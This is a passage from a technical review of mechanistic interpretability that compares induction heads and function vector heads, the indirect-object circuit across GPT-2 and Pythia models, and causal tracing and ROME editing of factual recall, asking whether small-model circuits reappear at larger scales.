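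The most serious problem with the token-loss difference is that it is nearly the same in a two-layer model and in one with 13 billion parameters. The larger model predicts better at every position, but it gains most of its advantage within the first ten tokens, before the positions the measure compares. Few-shot ability is much greater in large models, so the token-loss difference cannot be tracking it.

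### Heads that represent the task

The main rival explanation of few-shot learning came from research on larger models. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, studied models with 6 to 70 billion parameters and looked for heads whose output represents the task itself. They used a form of activation patching:

1. Run the model on many prompts with correct examples of one task, such as giving antonyms, and average each head's output at the last token.
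2. Shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.

In symbols, the score of head *a* on task *t* is

P(right answer | shuffled prompt, a := ā(t)) − P(right answer | shuffled prompt),

where ā(t) is the average from step 1. Heads that score highly across many tasks are function vector heads. Todd and colleagues selected ten of the 448 heads in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and 100 of the 5,120 in the largest Llama 2 model. Summing the selected heads' average outputs for one task gives a function vector. They then added this vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the layers, while the model processed a prompt with shuffled examples or none at all.

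| Model | No examples | No examples, with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX, 20 billion | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These are average accuracies on six tasks, counting only questions that the model answers correctly when given ten proper examples. The vector also works in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued a sentence that opened with a question about a word's meaning, it produced the word's antonym 1.5 per cent of the time without the vector and 55.2 per cent with it.

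The same antonym vector works for any word, so it can't contain the answer. Its effect falls sharply when researchers add it in late layers, which suggests that it triggers a computation in later layers. On few-shot prompts, function vector heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples. This resembles what induction heads do, but not all function vector heads behave like induction heads on other repeated text.

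### Comparing the two kinds of head

Yin and Steinhardt compared the two kinds of head in 12 models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the four GPT-2 models (117 million to 1.6 billion), and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They scored every head on prefix matching and on Todd and colleagues' measure. They counted the top 2 per cent on the first score as induction heads and the top 2 per cent on the second as function vector heads. The two groups shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent in the other five. But the scores were correlated. In most models, the function vector heads ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors.

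Removing the strongest induction heads also removes some heads that carry function vectors, which can make an ablation study misleading. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran their ablations in two ways. In both, they replaced the outputs of 1 to 20 per cent of all heads with averages and measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples per prompt. They had scored the function vector heads on a separate set of 26 tasks.

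First they removed heads purely by score. Ablating induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than ablating random heads did, but less than ablating function vector heads. Then they excluded the overlap, sparing the top 2 per cent of function vector heads when they ablated induction heads, and the top 2 per cent of induction heads when they ablated function vector heads. With this control, the results depended on both the size of the model and the measure:

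| Model size | Few-shot accuracy | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | Both kinds have similar effects | Neither has much more effect than random heads |
| 345 million to 1 billion | Function vector heads matter more | Induction heads matter more |
| Over 1 billion | Function vector heads matter much more, and induction heads about as little as random ones | Induction heads matter more, by a margin that shrinks with size |

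The few-shot results are evidence against transfer, even within the Pythia family. Someone who studied only the 70-million-parameter model would overestimate how much induction heads contribute to few-shot learning in the larger ones. However, the results don't clearly show that small and large models solve the same task in different ways, because function vector scores are very low in the smallest Pythia model, which may be too small to form function vector heads.

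The comparison also favours function vector heads because researchers select them for their effect on few-shot answers, but select induction heads for where they attend in random text. It is therefore not very surprising that function vector heads matter more for few-shot accuracy. Testing on separate tasks only partly removes this bias. However, the selection method doesn't explain why the gap widens with model size.

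Function vector heads are also a mixed group. In three Pythia models, *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) distinguishes "writers", which push the model towards the right answer, from "cancellers", which push against it. Zero-ablating the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in every setting. Ablating all the heads together therefore understates how much the writers contribute.

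Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through the training of the Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at about step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared and kept rising gradually until the end of training. Many function vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which later declined. No head changed from a function vector head into an induction head.

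Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a stepping stone to a more effective mechanism, which then partly replaces it. Another possibility is that these heads implement both mechanisms, and that their induction scores fall because their attention becomes more varied. This explanation fits less well with the finding that ablating function vector heads with low induction scores harms performance. But the stepping-stone account doesn't explain the function vector heads that never had high induction scores. A direct test would be to remove induction heads during training and see whether function vector heads still form.

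### Later tests

Induction heads remain essential when the answer is already in the prompt, even if finding it takes more than literal matching. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models* (2025). They took eight random tokens, arranged them in four orders, and repeated each arrangement eight times in a shuffled sequence. A token could have several successors, and the right one depended on the current arrangement. They also built harder sequences in which the arrangements followed repeating patterns.

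Ablating all the induction heads reduced the two smaller models' performance to chance. The 3-billion-parameter model performed much worse but stayed above chance. Ablating the same number of other heads had little effect.

Induction heads in early layers attended to all the possible successors, whereas some in later layers learned to pick the right one. Those later heads relied on other heads that carry information forward from preceding tokens. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Saanum and colleagues ablated one head that attends to the previous token. An induction head in the next layer still attended to successors, but it almost completely lost the ability to choose among them. The two-layer models have the same pairing of heads, but here the previous-token head has an additional role. The result is compatible with Yin and Steinhardt's because the task still involves continuing repeated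 sequences.

If induction heads drove few-shot learning, strengthening them should improve it. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this in models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, using equal compute for all versions of each size. They mixed snippets of 20 random tokens, each followed by an exact copy, into the training text, and made the snippets less frequent as training went on. In the two smaller models, induction heads emerged two or three layers earlier than in models trained only on natural text. Few-shot performance barely changed. On standard benchmarks, for example, the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 23.9 with the snippets and 23.6 without.

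At 1 billion parameters, the snippets did not strengthen induction. The model trained on natural text had higher early peaks and did best on simple word tasks from Todd and colleagues. The evidence against induction heads therefore comes from the two smaller sizes. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) gives weak evidence in the same direction. Across eight small models, higher induction scores went with larger gains from context, but the correlation was not statistically significant (0.57, p = 0.139). Even the 70-million-parameter Pythia model scored 0.87 out of a possible 1, so there is little room for induction scores to explain differences between models.

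Sabry and Belz also ablated the top 2 per cent of induction heads in each layer, which in models this narrow means one head per layer. The figures are relative changes in accuracy on the word tasks:

| Model size | Natural text, induction heads ablated | Natural text, random heads ablated | Copy snippets, induction heads ablated | Copy snippets, random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
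| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

The models trained with snippets depended less on their top induction heads, perhaps because they had spare ones. In the smallest model, removing random heads produced a gain of 17 per cent, which suggests that its results are noisy. The drop of 19.5 per cent at 1 billion parameters seems to contradict Yin and Steinhardt, but Sabry and Belz chose heads by induction score alone, so some of those heads may also have carried function vectors. The same doubt applies to an earlier study by Crosbie and Shutova, which Sabry and Belz cite for a drop of up to about 32 per cent in few-shot gains.

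How a model is trained also affects how much it relies on induction heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, October 2026) compared three 36-layer models trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The first was an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model. The second began with four layers and grew by duplicating blocks of layers. The third ran a block of eight layers twice on each pass, so it had 28 distinct layers.

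They repeated Yin and Steinhardt's ablations, again excluding overlapping heads, and found the same pattern in all three models. Function vector heads mattered more for few-shot performance, and induction heads mattered more for the token-loss difference. But when they ablated many heads, removing induction heads hurt both measures more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. Heads from the original four-layer network carried over to the larger grown model because training copied them. Ten of the grown model's twelve strongest induction heads descended from two of those original heads.

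Kapl and colleagues also measured how much ablating 9 per cent of heads raised the loss at each position in the text. After the early tokens, removing function vector heads raised the loss by a fairly constant amount, and the token-loss difference does not capture that kind of increase. The increase from removing induction heads grew with position, but in the ordinary model function vector heads remained more important even for later tokens. Induction heads can therefore have the larger effect on the token-loss difference without being the main reason that a model predicts later tokens well.

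### Are function vector heads generalised induction heads?

Defenders of the 2022 hypothesis can reply that function vector heads are a more general kind of induction head. Olsson and colleagues never claimed that literal copying explained everything in large models, and fuzzy induction heads might develop into function vector heads with enough training. The heads that change roles during training fit this account, as does the translation head in the 13-billion-parameter model, which scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying. Other researchers have extended the idea of induction beyond single tokens, including to "concept induction heads", which copy concepts (Feucht et al., 2025), and symbolic induction heads.

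The reply is a plausible account of where the heads attend. Both kinds attend to earlier parts of the prompt that are relevant to the current prediction, and their scores are correlated. It is a much less plausible account of what the heads output. An induction head raises the score of the token it attends to, whereas the summed output of function vector heads can make a model produce the opposite of a word even when the prompt contains no examples to copy from. Todd and colleagues also tested whether a function vector is just a list of likely answers. They found that the vectors often encode words the task can produce, but that this information alone was not enough to reproduce their effect.

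Stretching the term "induction head" to cover every head that finds and uses relevant earlier text also makes the hypothesis almost impossible to refute. Under the original definition, the hypothesis can be tested, and it appears to be wrong for few-shot learning in models with more than 1 billion parameters. The direct comparisons stop at 7 billion parameters, so they don't show whether this holds for the largest models. Finding function vector heads doesn't explain few-shot learning in the way that the two-head circuit explains copying. Researchers identify these heads by their effect, which doesn't show how a head turns ten examples into a representation of the task.

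## Does the indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 small reappear in larger models?

The circuit that picks the right name in GPT-2 small has 26 heads, while induction needs only two. This makes it a stricter test of transfer, because a larger model could contain every type of head in the circuit and still connect them differently. The main connections reappear in GPT-2 medium and in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, although some heads have a different effect there. The circuit has been only partly tested in larger models.

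### How GPT-2 small picks the name

In indirect object identification, a model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name of the indirect object (Mary) rather than the subject (John). Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small scored the indirect object above the subject in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 sentences.

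One way to solve the task is to list the names, drop any that occurs twice and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argue that GPT-2 small does this with seven types of attention head, listed here roughly in the order in which they act:

| Head type | Number | Position where it acts | Where it attends | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | "went" | First "John" | That the preceding word was "John" |
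| Duplicate-token | 3 | Second "John" | First "John" | The position of the first "John" |
| Induction | 4 | Second "John" | "went" | The same position, and the fact that "John" is repeated |
| S-inhibition ("S" for subject) | 4 | Final "to" | Second "John" | A signal to avoid "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Final "to" | Mostly "Mary" | A higher score for the name it attends to |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Final "to" | Mostly "Mary" | A lower score for the name it attends to |
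| Backup name mover | 8 | Final "to" | Varies | A higher score for a name, mainly when the name movers are missing |

The S-inhibition heads send the name movers two signals, one for the name to avoid and one for the position to avoid, whatever name is there. Wang and colleagues separated the two using sentences that reversed only one, and found that the position signal influenced the logit difference about 2.3 times as much as the name signal. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, reports a ratio of about 2.6 on a different set of prompts.

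The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Replacing these heads' outputs with those from sentences with a different position signal did at least 88 per cent as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name but not its position did less than 8 per cent as much. The induction heads' output therefore serves, unusually, as a pointer to the first "John" instead of promoting "went".

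Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they ablated all three name movers. They expected the circuit to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because other heads had taken over. They named the eight with the largest direct effect backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these behave much like ordinary name movers. The others differ, and one of them seems to copy the subject of a clause. Wang and colleagues suggested that this self-repair comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network. The negative name movers are also puzzling, because they make the model less confident in the right answer. They may protect it against the high loss that a confident mistake would bring.

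### What the original tests left open

The indirect-object circuit kept 87 per cent of GPT-2 small's logit difference but failed the hardest completeness test. The sets of attention heads that revealed the failure usually included several types of head and had no obvious interpretation.

Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, which left out all the backup and negative heads and some of the heads that detect repetition. Its score was 0.1 away from the model's, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so it would look at least as good on faithfulness alone. But it matched the model less well when they removed whole types of head, because the model could often compensate with other heads that the simpler circuit lacked.

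The account also explains little about what the MLPs contribute. It uses 26 heads to show how information about the names moves through the sentence, but Wang and colleagues left the MLPs in place throughout. Removing any single MLP except the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones together left the model unable to perform the task.

Judging whether a larger model's circuit differs also requires knowing how much the circuit varies among models of the same size. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that Stanford researchers had trained with different random seeds. All six models were at least 98.9 per cent accurate on the task. He and colleagues replaced the outputs of a few heads at the last word with outputs from a prompt that had the opposite answer, and counted how often the model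 changed its answer. To change the answer 90 per cent of the time, they had to replace three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of the other five models. At a threshold of 95 per cent, some of the five needed two heads and some needed three. A difference of one or two heads between a small model and a large one is therefore no evidence that size changed the circuit.

### The circuit in GPT-2 medium

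Wang and colleagues took a first look at GPT-2 medium, which has about three times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. They found that a few heads again had most of the direct effect on the output, but not all of these heads attended to the two names, so they expected more complex behaviour.

Merullo and colleagues then worked backwards through the model with path patching, as Wang and colleagues had done in GPT-2 small. They found the same chain, in which duplicate-token and induction heads detect the repeated name and feed three inhibition heads in layers 12 and 13. The inhibition heads steer a larger group of mover heads in layers 14 to 19 away from that name. GPT-2 medium gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated one in all 1,000 test sentences.

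The circuits in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium differ in one substantial way. GPT-2 medium has a negative mover head, 19.1, that attends only to the second "John" and lowers the score for "John", which helps the model. The negative heads in GPT-2 small lower the score for "Mary". Head 19.1 was the most important single head for the logit difference. It is also influenced by a mostly different set of heads, so GPT-2 medium has a second route to the answer that does not go through the inhibition heads. A researcher who expected an exact copy of the small circuit would have correctly predicted that a negative head exists but been wrong about how it affects the answer.

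Merullo and colleagues compared this circuit with the one for a task about colours. After one worked example, the prompt lists three coloured objects and asks for the colour of one. The researchers took the 2 per cent of heads that mattered most for each task. Of the 32 distinct heads, 25 (78 per cent) mattered for both tasks. Of the other seven, the three inhibition heads and head 19.1 mattered only for names, and three "content gatherer" heads, which collect information about the object in question, mattered only for colours. An overlap of 78 per cent is much higher than one would expect for unrelated tasks. A task about completing year ranges, for example, shared only 3 of its 18 components with the name circuit.

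GPT-2 medium answered only 49.6 per cent of the colour questions correctly, but its answer was always one of the three colours in the question. The mover heads were copying colours, but often the wrong one. The inhibition heads were also active, but they spread their attention over all the colours. The name circuit suggested that the errors could be corrected by making the inhibition heads attend only to the two wrong colours, which should turn the mover heads away from those colours.

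Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and head 19.1 to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours:

| Heads changed | Accuracy on the colour task |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Head 19.1 only | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The change introduced no new errors. The gain in accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers used the right answers to choose where the altered heads should attend, and head 19.1 lowers the score of whatever it attends to. The response of the mover heads is better evidence. The researchers had not altered these heads directly, but they attended less to the wrong colours, and their average contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. Merullo and colleagues had used a circuit first found in GPT-2 small to predict this effect in a larger model on a different task.

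### Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters

Tigges and colleagues tested transfer across a wider range of sizes and throughout training. In each Pythia model with up to 2.8 billion parameters, they scored every edge with EAP-IG, a form of edge attribution patching. They then searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance, using at most 5 per cent of its edges. They repeated this at checkpoints over 300 billion tokens of training, for the name task and three others: completing year ranges, choosing "he" or "she", and making verbs agree with their subjects.

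The 70-million-parameter model never learned the name task. In the others, name mover heads appeared after roughly 2 to 8 billion tokens of training, as performance improved or just before. The models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned the task soonest, while the learning curves of the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models looked more like that of the 160-million-parameter model.

To check how the heads were connected, Tigges and colleagues used path patching to measure each link in the chain. For a group of heads *H* that feeds a later group (or the output) *R*, the score was

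score = (effect of ablating *H* by way of *R*) / (effect of ablating everything that could influence *R*).

As an invented example, suppose that ablating the S-inhibition heads' input to the name movers lowers the logit difference by 1.8, and that ablating all the heads upstream of the name movers lowers it by 3.0. The score is then 1.8 / 3.0, or 60 per cent. The actual scores, for models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, were high for all three links:

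| Heads | What they feed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers and copy suppression heads | The output | Above 70% |
| S-inhibition | Name movers and copy suppression heads | Generally above 50% |
| Induction and duplicate-token | S-inhibition heads | Generally above 50% |

Copy suppression heads lower the score of an earlier word that the model is already likely to predict. Tigges and colleagues equate them with the negative heads of the original circuit, but in Pythia they help with the task. When these heads act, both names already have high scores, and the heads lower the score of the name that appears more often, "John". The S-inhibition heads guide the name movers but not the copy suppression heads. Head 19.1 in GPT-2 medium also lowers the score for "John" and relies mostly on other heads. On this point, the larger models resemble one another more than they resemble GPT-2 small, the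 focus of most of the research.

The circuits also differ at the first step. Pythia-160M's circuit lacks the duplicate-token heads found in the larger models' circuits. It still performs the step, because induction heads supply the same information about where the repeated name first occurred.

Individual heads also changed roles during training. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one after about 30 billion, when other heads took over the role. On the year task, head 5.9 stopped promoting the next item in a sequence late in training, just as head 11.0 began promoting it more strongly. Even so, the three link scores in the name circuit stayed stable after the circuit formed.

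Larger models tended to have larger circuits. Tigges and colleagues averaged the number of components in each circuit over training. This average correlated with model size at 0.72 for the indirect-object task and for verb agreement, 0.9 for year ranges and 0.6 for pronouns. These correlations are rough because they come from only a handful of models, and larger models also have more heads that a circuit could include. Circuit size also fluctuated during training without a clear pattern.

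*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits one prompt at a time, starting from the components that affect the answer directly and working backwards to the earlier signals that made each head attend where it did. On the name task, these circuits averaged 85 nodes in GPT-2 small, 76 in Pythia-160M and 87 in Gemma-2 2B, which has over ten times as many parameters as either of the others. The number of edges grew more, from 154 in GPT-2 small to 215 in Gemma. Perhaps some of the growth that Tigges and colleagues observed came from combining many prompts, but the methods and model families also differ. An automated test found reliable short descriptions for 63 per cent of the signals in GPT-2 small, but only 31 per cent in Gemma.

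Tigges and colleagues give the best evidence that this circuit reappears in larger models. However, their tasks were easy, their circuit searches stopped at 2.8 billion parameters, and their models all came from one family and had the same training data. The result may not extend to other families, since Pythia and GPT-2 models differed on the name task in Sun and Toneva's equivalence test.

The link scores show that the expected links matter, but they could miss a second mechanism that appears only in larger models. Tigges and colleagues looked for head types that they already knew from GPT-2 small, and at a score of 50 per cent, other heads could have just as much influence.

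### Prompts that break the description

If GPT-2 small only removed repeated names, it should fail when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary was happy", before "John gave a drink to". The model then preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent in a control where the extra sentence repeated John instead. Repeating both names therefore makes the model less accurate, as this account predicts, but the account does not explain how the model still chose the right name 77 per cent of the time.

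Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for an explanation. They ran the full model and the original circuit on sentences that mentioned Mary one, two or three times. They then built expanded circuits for the altered sentences. The figures are logit differences:

| Mentions of "Mary" | Full model | Original circuit | Expanded circuit |
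|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | Not needed |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit outperformed the full model on sentences where its supposed algorithm should fail. On sentences that mention "Mary" three times, its faithfulness score was 259 per cent. This happened because the test ablates every path outside the circuit. The original circuit included paths to the duplicate-token heads only from the second "John", so the ablation removed the information that "Mary" was repeated too. The circuit could then detect only the repetition of "John" and consistently suppressed that name, which favoured the right answer, "Mary". Nainani and colleagues call this effect "S2 Hacking". It doesn't occur in the full model, where one S-inhibition head divides its attention between the later mentions of the two names.

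To find out what the full model does on the altered sentences, they restored the paths from the repeated "Mary" and ran path patching again. All 26 original heads still mattered, and they found no need to add others. The circuit grew from 110 edges to 120 for sentences that mention Mary twice, where it recovered 77 per cent of the model's performance, and to 130 for sentences that mention her three times, where it recovered 78 per cent.

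Word order partly determines which of two repeated names the model chooses. With two mentions of Mary, the model's logit difference was about 2.8 when Mary came first in the sentence and 1.2 when John did. Previous-token head 2.2 attends mostly to whichever name comes first. Nainani and colleagues did not work out the rest of the mechanism.

The 26 heads were a good guide to which parts of GPT-2 small perform the task, but the three-step description was incomplete. Merullo et al. and Tigges et al. also used sentences with only one repeated name, so their results support transfer to larger models only for those sentences. A larger model could still handle harder sentences differently.

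Even ordinary changes in wording can alter the mechanism. Franco and colleagues found that circuits for individual prompts fall into distinct groups. In GPT-2 small the groups depend heavily on the order of the names, while in Pythia-160M they depend on smaller changes in wording. Heads in different groups receive different signals for finding the right name. The prompts may also determine whether GPT-2 small can do the task. Using a different set of prompts, Xu found that the model preferred the right name only 57 per cent of the time. Xu concluded that GPT-2 small does not solve the task and instead compared three models with about a billion active parameters.

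### Tests above 7 billion parameters

Few causal tests of this task exist in models with more than 7 billion parameters, and those described here do not trace the chain from duplicate-token heads to name-mover heads.

He and colleagues tested seven instruction-tuned models, the largest a version of Qwen2.5 with 7.6 billion parameters. For the name task and two others, they searched for small sets of heads that could switch the model's answer. They recorded 223 claims of the form "at most *k* heads are enough" before testing them on new prompts, and 220 passed. This shows that a limited set of heads can control the answer in models of this size. But He and colleagues exchanged head outputs only at the last word, so they did not test the heads that detect the repeated name earlier in the sentence. They also did not identify what each head does.

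Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, searched for circuits in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They wrote seven versions of the name task, changing the number of people, the grammar, or whether the "names" were single letters. They then found a circuit for each version and tested it on related ones:

| Model | Both circuits carried over | Only one did | Neither did |
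|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0 pairs | 6 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Seven pairs per model are too few to rank the models, but the larger models do not appear to depend more on the exact prompt than GPT-2 small does. In all three, the name circuit that researchers find depends partly on the sentences they choose. The search identified sets of edges but did not assign roles to the heads, so it can't show whether the larger models use S-inhibition heads or name movers.

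*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) looks instead for a small subspace of the residual stream that controls the answer. Intervening on this subspace, which covers the second mention of the subject and the last word, reversed the choice of name in all six models tested: Llama-3.1, Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and three sizes of GPT-2. The leading correlation between pairs of models was 0.65, compared with 0.29 when the prompts were shuffled. In GPT-2 small's circuit, the decisive information also passes from the repeated name to the last word. The result is therefore compatible with a shared algorithm, but different heads could write and read that information in different ways.

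Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, ablated heads on this task in Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters. The study counted how many heads the task needed but did not test how they were connected. Measuring the three link scores of Tigges and colleagues in a model such as Llama-3.1-8B would test more directly whether the circuit reappears. A patching sweep over the model's heads would take far less compute than testing every edge.

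## Is factual recall carried out the same way in larger models?

To complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", a model has to recall the answer from its weights, whereas in the name task the circuit only has to pick the answer out of the sentence. The standard account of factual recall comes from GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). The first step in that account also occurs in newer models with up to 14 billion parameters. Attention layers seem to contribute more to recall in some model families than in others, and their contribution varies more by family than by model size.

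### Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the activations that carry a fact through GPT-2 XL's 48 layers. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that corrupts the prompt by adding noise rather than changing its words. They ran the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown", then ran it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" to obscure the subject. They then repeated the noisy run, each time restoring the clean activation at one token and one layer. An activation's effect is how much restoring it raises the probability of the right answer.

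In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered GPT-2 XL's probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Meng and colleagues were not surprised that states just before the answer mattered, but the importance of this earlier site was a new finding. Restoring MLP outputs there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

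They then froze the MLPs at the last subject token in their noisy state and repeated the restorations. Restoring the lowest layers no longer helped, because their effect depended on the MLPs above them. Freezing the attention layers did not have this effect. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers store the fact. These MLPs receive a representation of the subject and add remembered properties to it, and attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well.

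To test this, they tried to rewrite facts by changing a single MLP. An MLP's first weight matrix turns the residual stream into neuron activations, and its second matrix, *W*, turns those activations into the output. Meng and colleagues treated *W* as a memory in which each subject has a key *k* (the neuron activations) and a value *v* (the output), so that *Wk* ≈ *v*. Their editing method, ROME, has three steps:

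1. Average the neuron activations at the subject's last token over 50 random opening texts. This gives the subject's key, k\*.
2. Search for an output, v\*, that makes the model give the new answer.
3. Replace *W* with W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

Multiplying the new matrix by k\* gives exactly v\*. The matrix *C*, estimated from Wikipedia text, summarises the keys that ordinary text produces and keeps changes to other memories small.

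After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new, false answer a higher probability than the true one in 100 per cent of cases, and in 96.4 per cent when the question was reworded. For similar subjects, which the edit should not affect, it gave the true answer the higher probability in 75.4 per cent of cases, compared with 78.1 per cent before the edit. The results for GPT-J were similar, at 99.9, 99.1 and 78.9 per cent respectively. Edits to GPT-2 XL generalised best when made at the last subject token and in the middle layers, with a peak at layer 18, which roughly matched the tracing results.

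### From subject to answer in three steps

Causal tracing shows where information about a fact sits, but not how the model selects one property of the subject from the many it knows. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied this in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 facts that each model recalled correctly. One of their examples is "Beats Music is owned by", which the model completes with "Apple":

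1. **Enrichment.** In the early layers, the MLPs add information about Beats Music to the residual stream at "Music", the last token of the subject.
2. **Relation.** Attention carries information from "is owned by" to the end of the prompt, which then holds a kind of query for an owner.
3. **Extraction.** In later layers, attention heads at the end of the prompt attend to "Music" and draw out "Apple".

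Geva and colleagues observed the enrichment by multiplying the residual stream at the last subject token by the unembedding matrix and taking the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the later layers, nearly half of the 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Zeroing ten consecutive early MLPs in GPT-2 XL reduced this share by about 88 per cent, while zeroing attention layers reduced it by less than 30 per cent.

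The other two steps were tested by blocking attention from the last position to chosen tokens over a window of layers. Blocking attention to tokens outside the subject lowered the probability of the answer by 35 to 45 per cent. Blocking attention to the subject lowered it by up to 60 per cent. This drop was largest when attention was blocked in later layers, so the relation reaches the last position before the fact.

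In 68.2 per cent of the GPT-2 XL prompts, the final answer was the top token in the output of at least one attention layer, compared with 31.3 per cent for MLPs. Just before extraction, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's representation, so the attention heads don't simply copy the highest-ranked token there.

The attention heads also seem to store some of the knowledge. In 30.2 per cent of extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3 per cent in GPT-J, the weights of a single head linked the subject to the answer. The two accounts therefore differ even about GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues attribute storage to the middle MLPs and copying to attention, while Geva and colleagues find enrichment in the lower MLPs too and subject-specific knowledge in the heads.

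The task does not seem to require one particular arrangement. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives two mathematical constructions that select the right property. One uses an MLP while attention treats all positions alike, and the other uses one attention head per relation and no MLP. Models trained in different ways might therefore divide the work between attention and MLPs differently.

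### Tracing a fact and editing it

Hase and colleagues found that the layer where an edit works best is largely unrelated to the layer that tracing picks out. Editing weights in other places could change the fact just as well, so ROME's success in the middle layers does not confirm the tracing results, though it had seemed to.

An edit can succeed at layers that tracing does not identify, because tracing looks for activations that carry the old answer, while an edit only has to put a new answer into the residual stream before the later heads read it. Many layers can do that, which is consistent with the conjecture that any middle layer could store any fact. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where the original fact was stored, and editing a larger model with ROME does not show that it stores facts as GPT-2 XL does.

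The relationship between tracing scores and editing success also varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, the correlation between tracing scores and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, because edits to Dream kept working in layers where the tracing scores had already declined. Gradient-based attribution and MLP ablation agreed closely with tracing in both models, so tracing probably located recall correctly in Dream even though it did not predict where edits would work.

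Tracing has its own problem, since its results can depend on how the prompt is worded. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), three prompts for the Eiffel Tower's location led to layers 16, 12 and 20. For the Space Needle, changing "is located in downtown" to "You can find the Space Needle in downtown" moved the result from layer 18 to layer 14. These are only a few examples, but they suggest that one shouldn't read much into a difference of a few layers between a small model and a large one.

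Failed edits are also hard to interpret. *ALOE* (2026) reports that ROME lost almost all its effectiveness over a long series of edits to Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as did MEMIT, which *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) presents as a method for editing many facts. But Meng and colleagues designed ROME to change one fact at a time. The failure could come from accumulated damage to the weights rather than from a difference in how Llama models store facts.

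### Answers that add up from weak contributions

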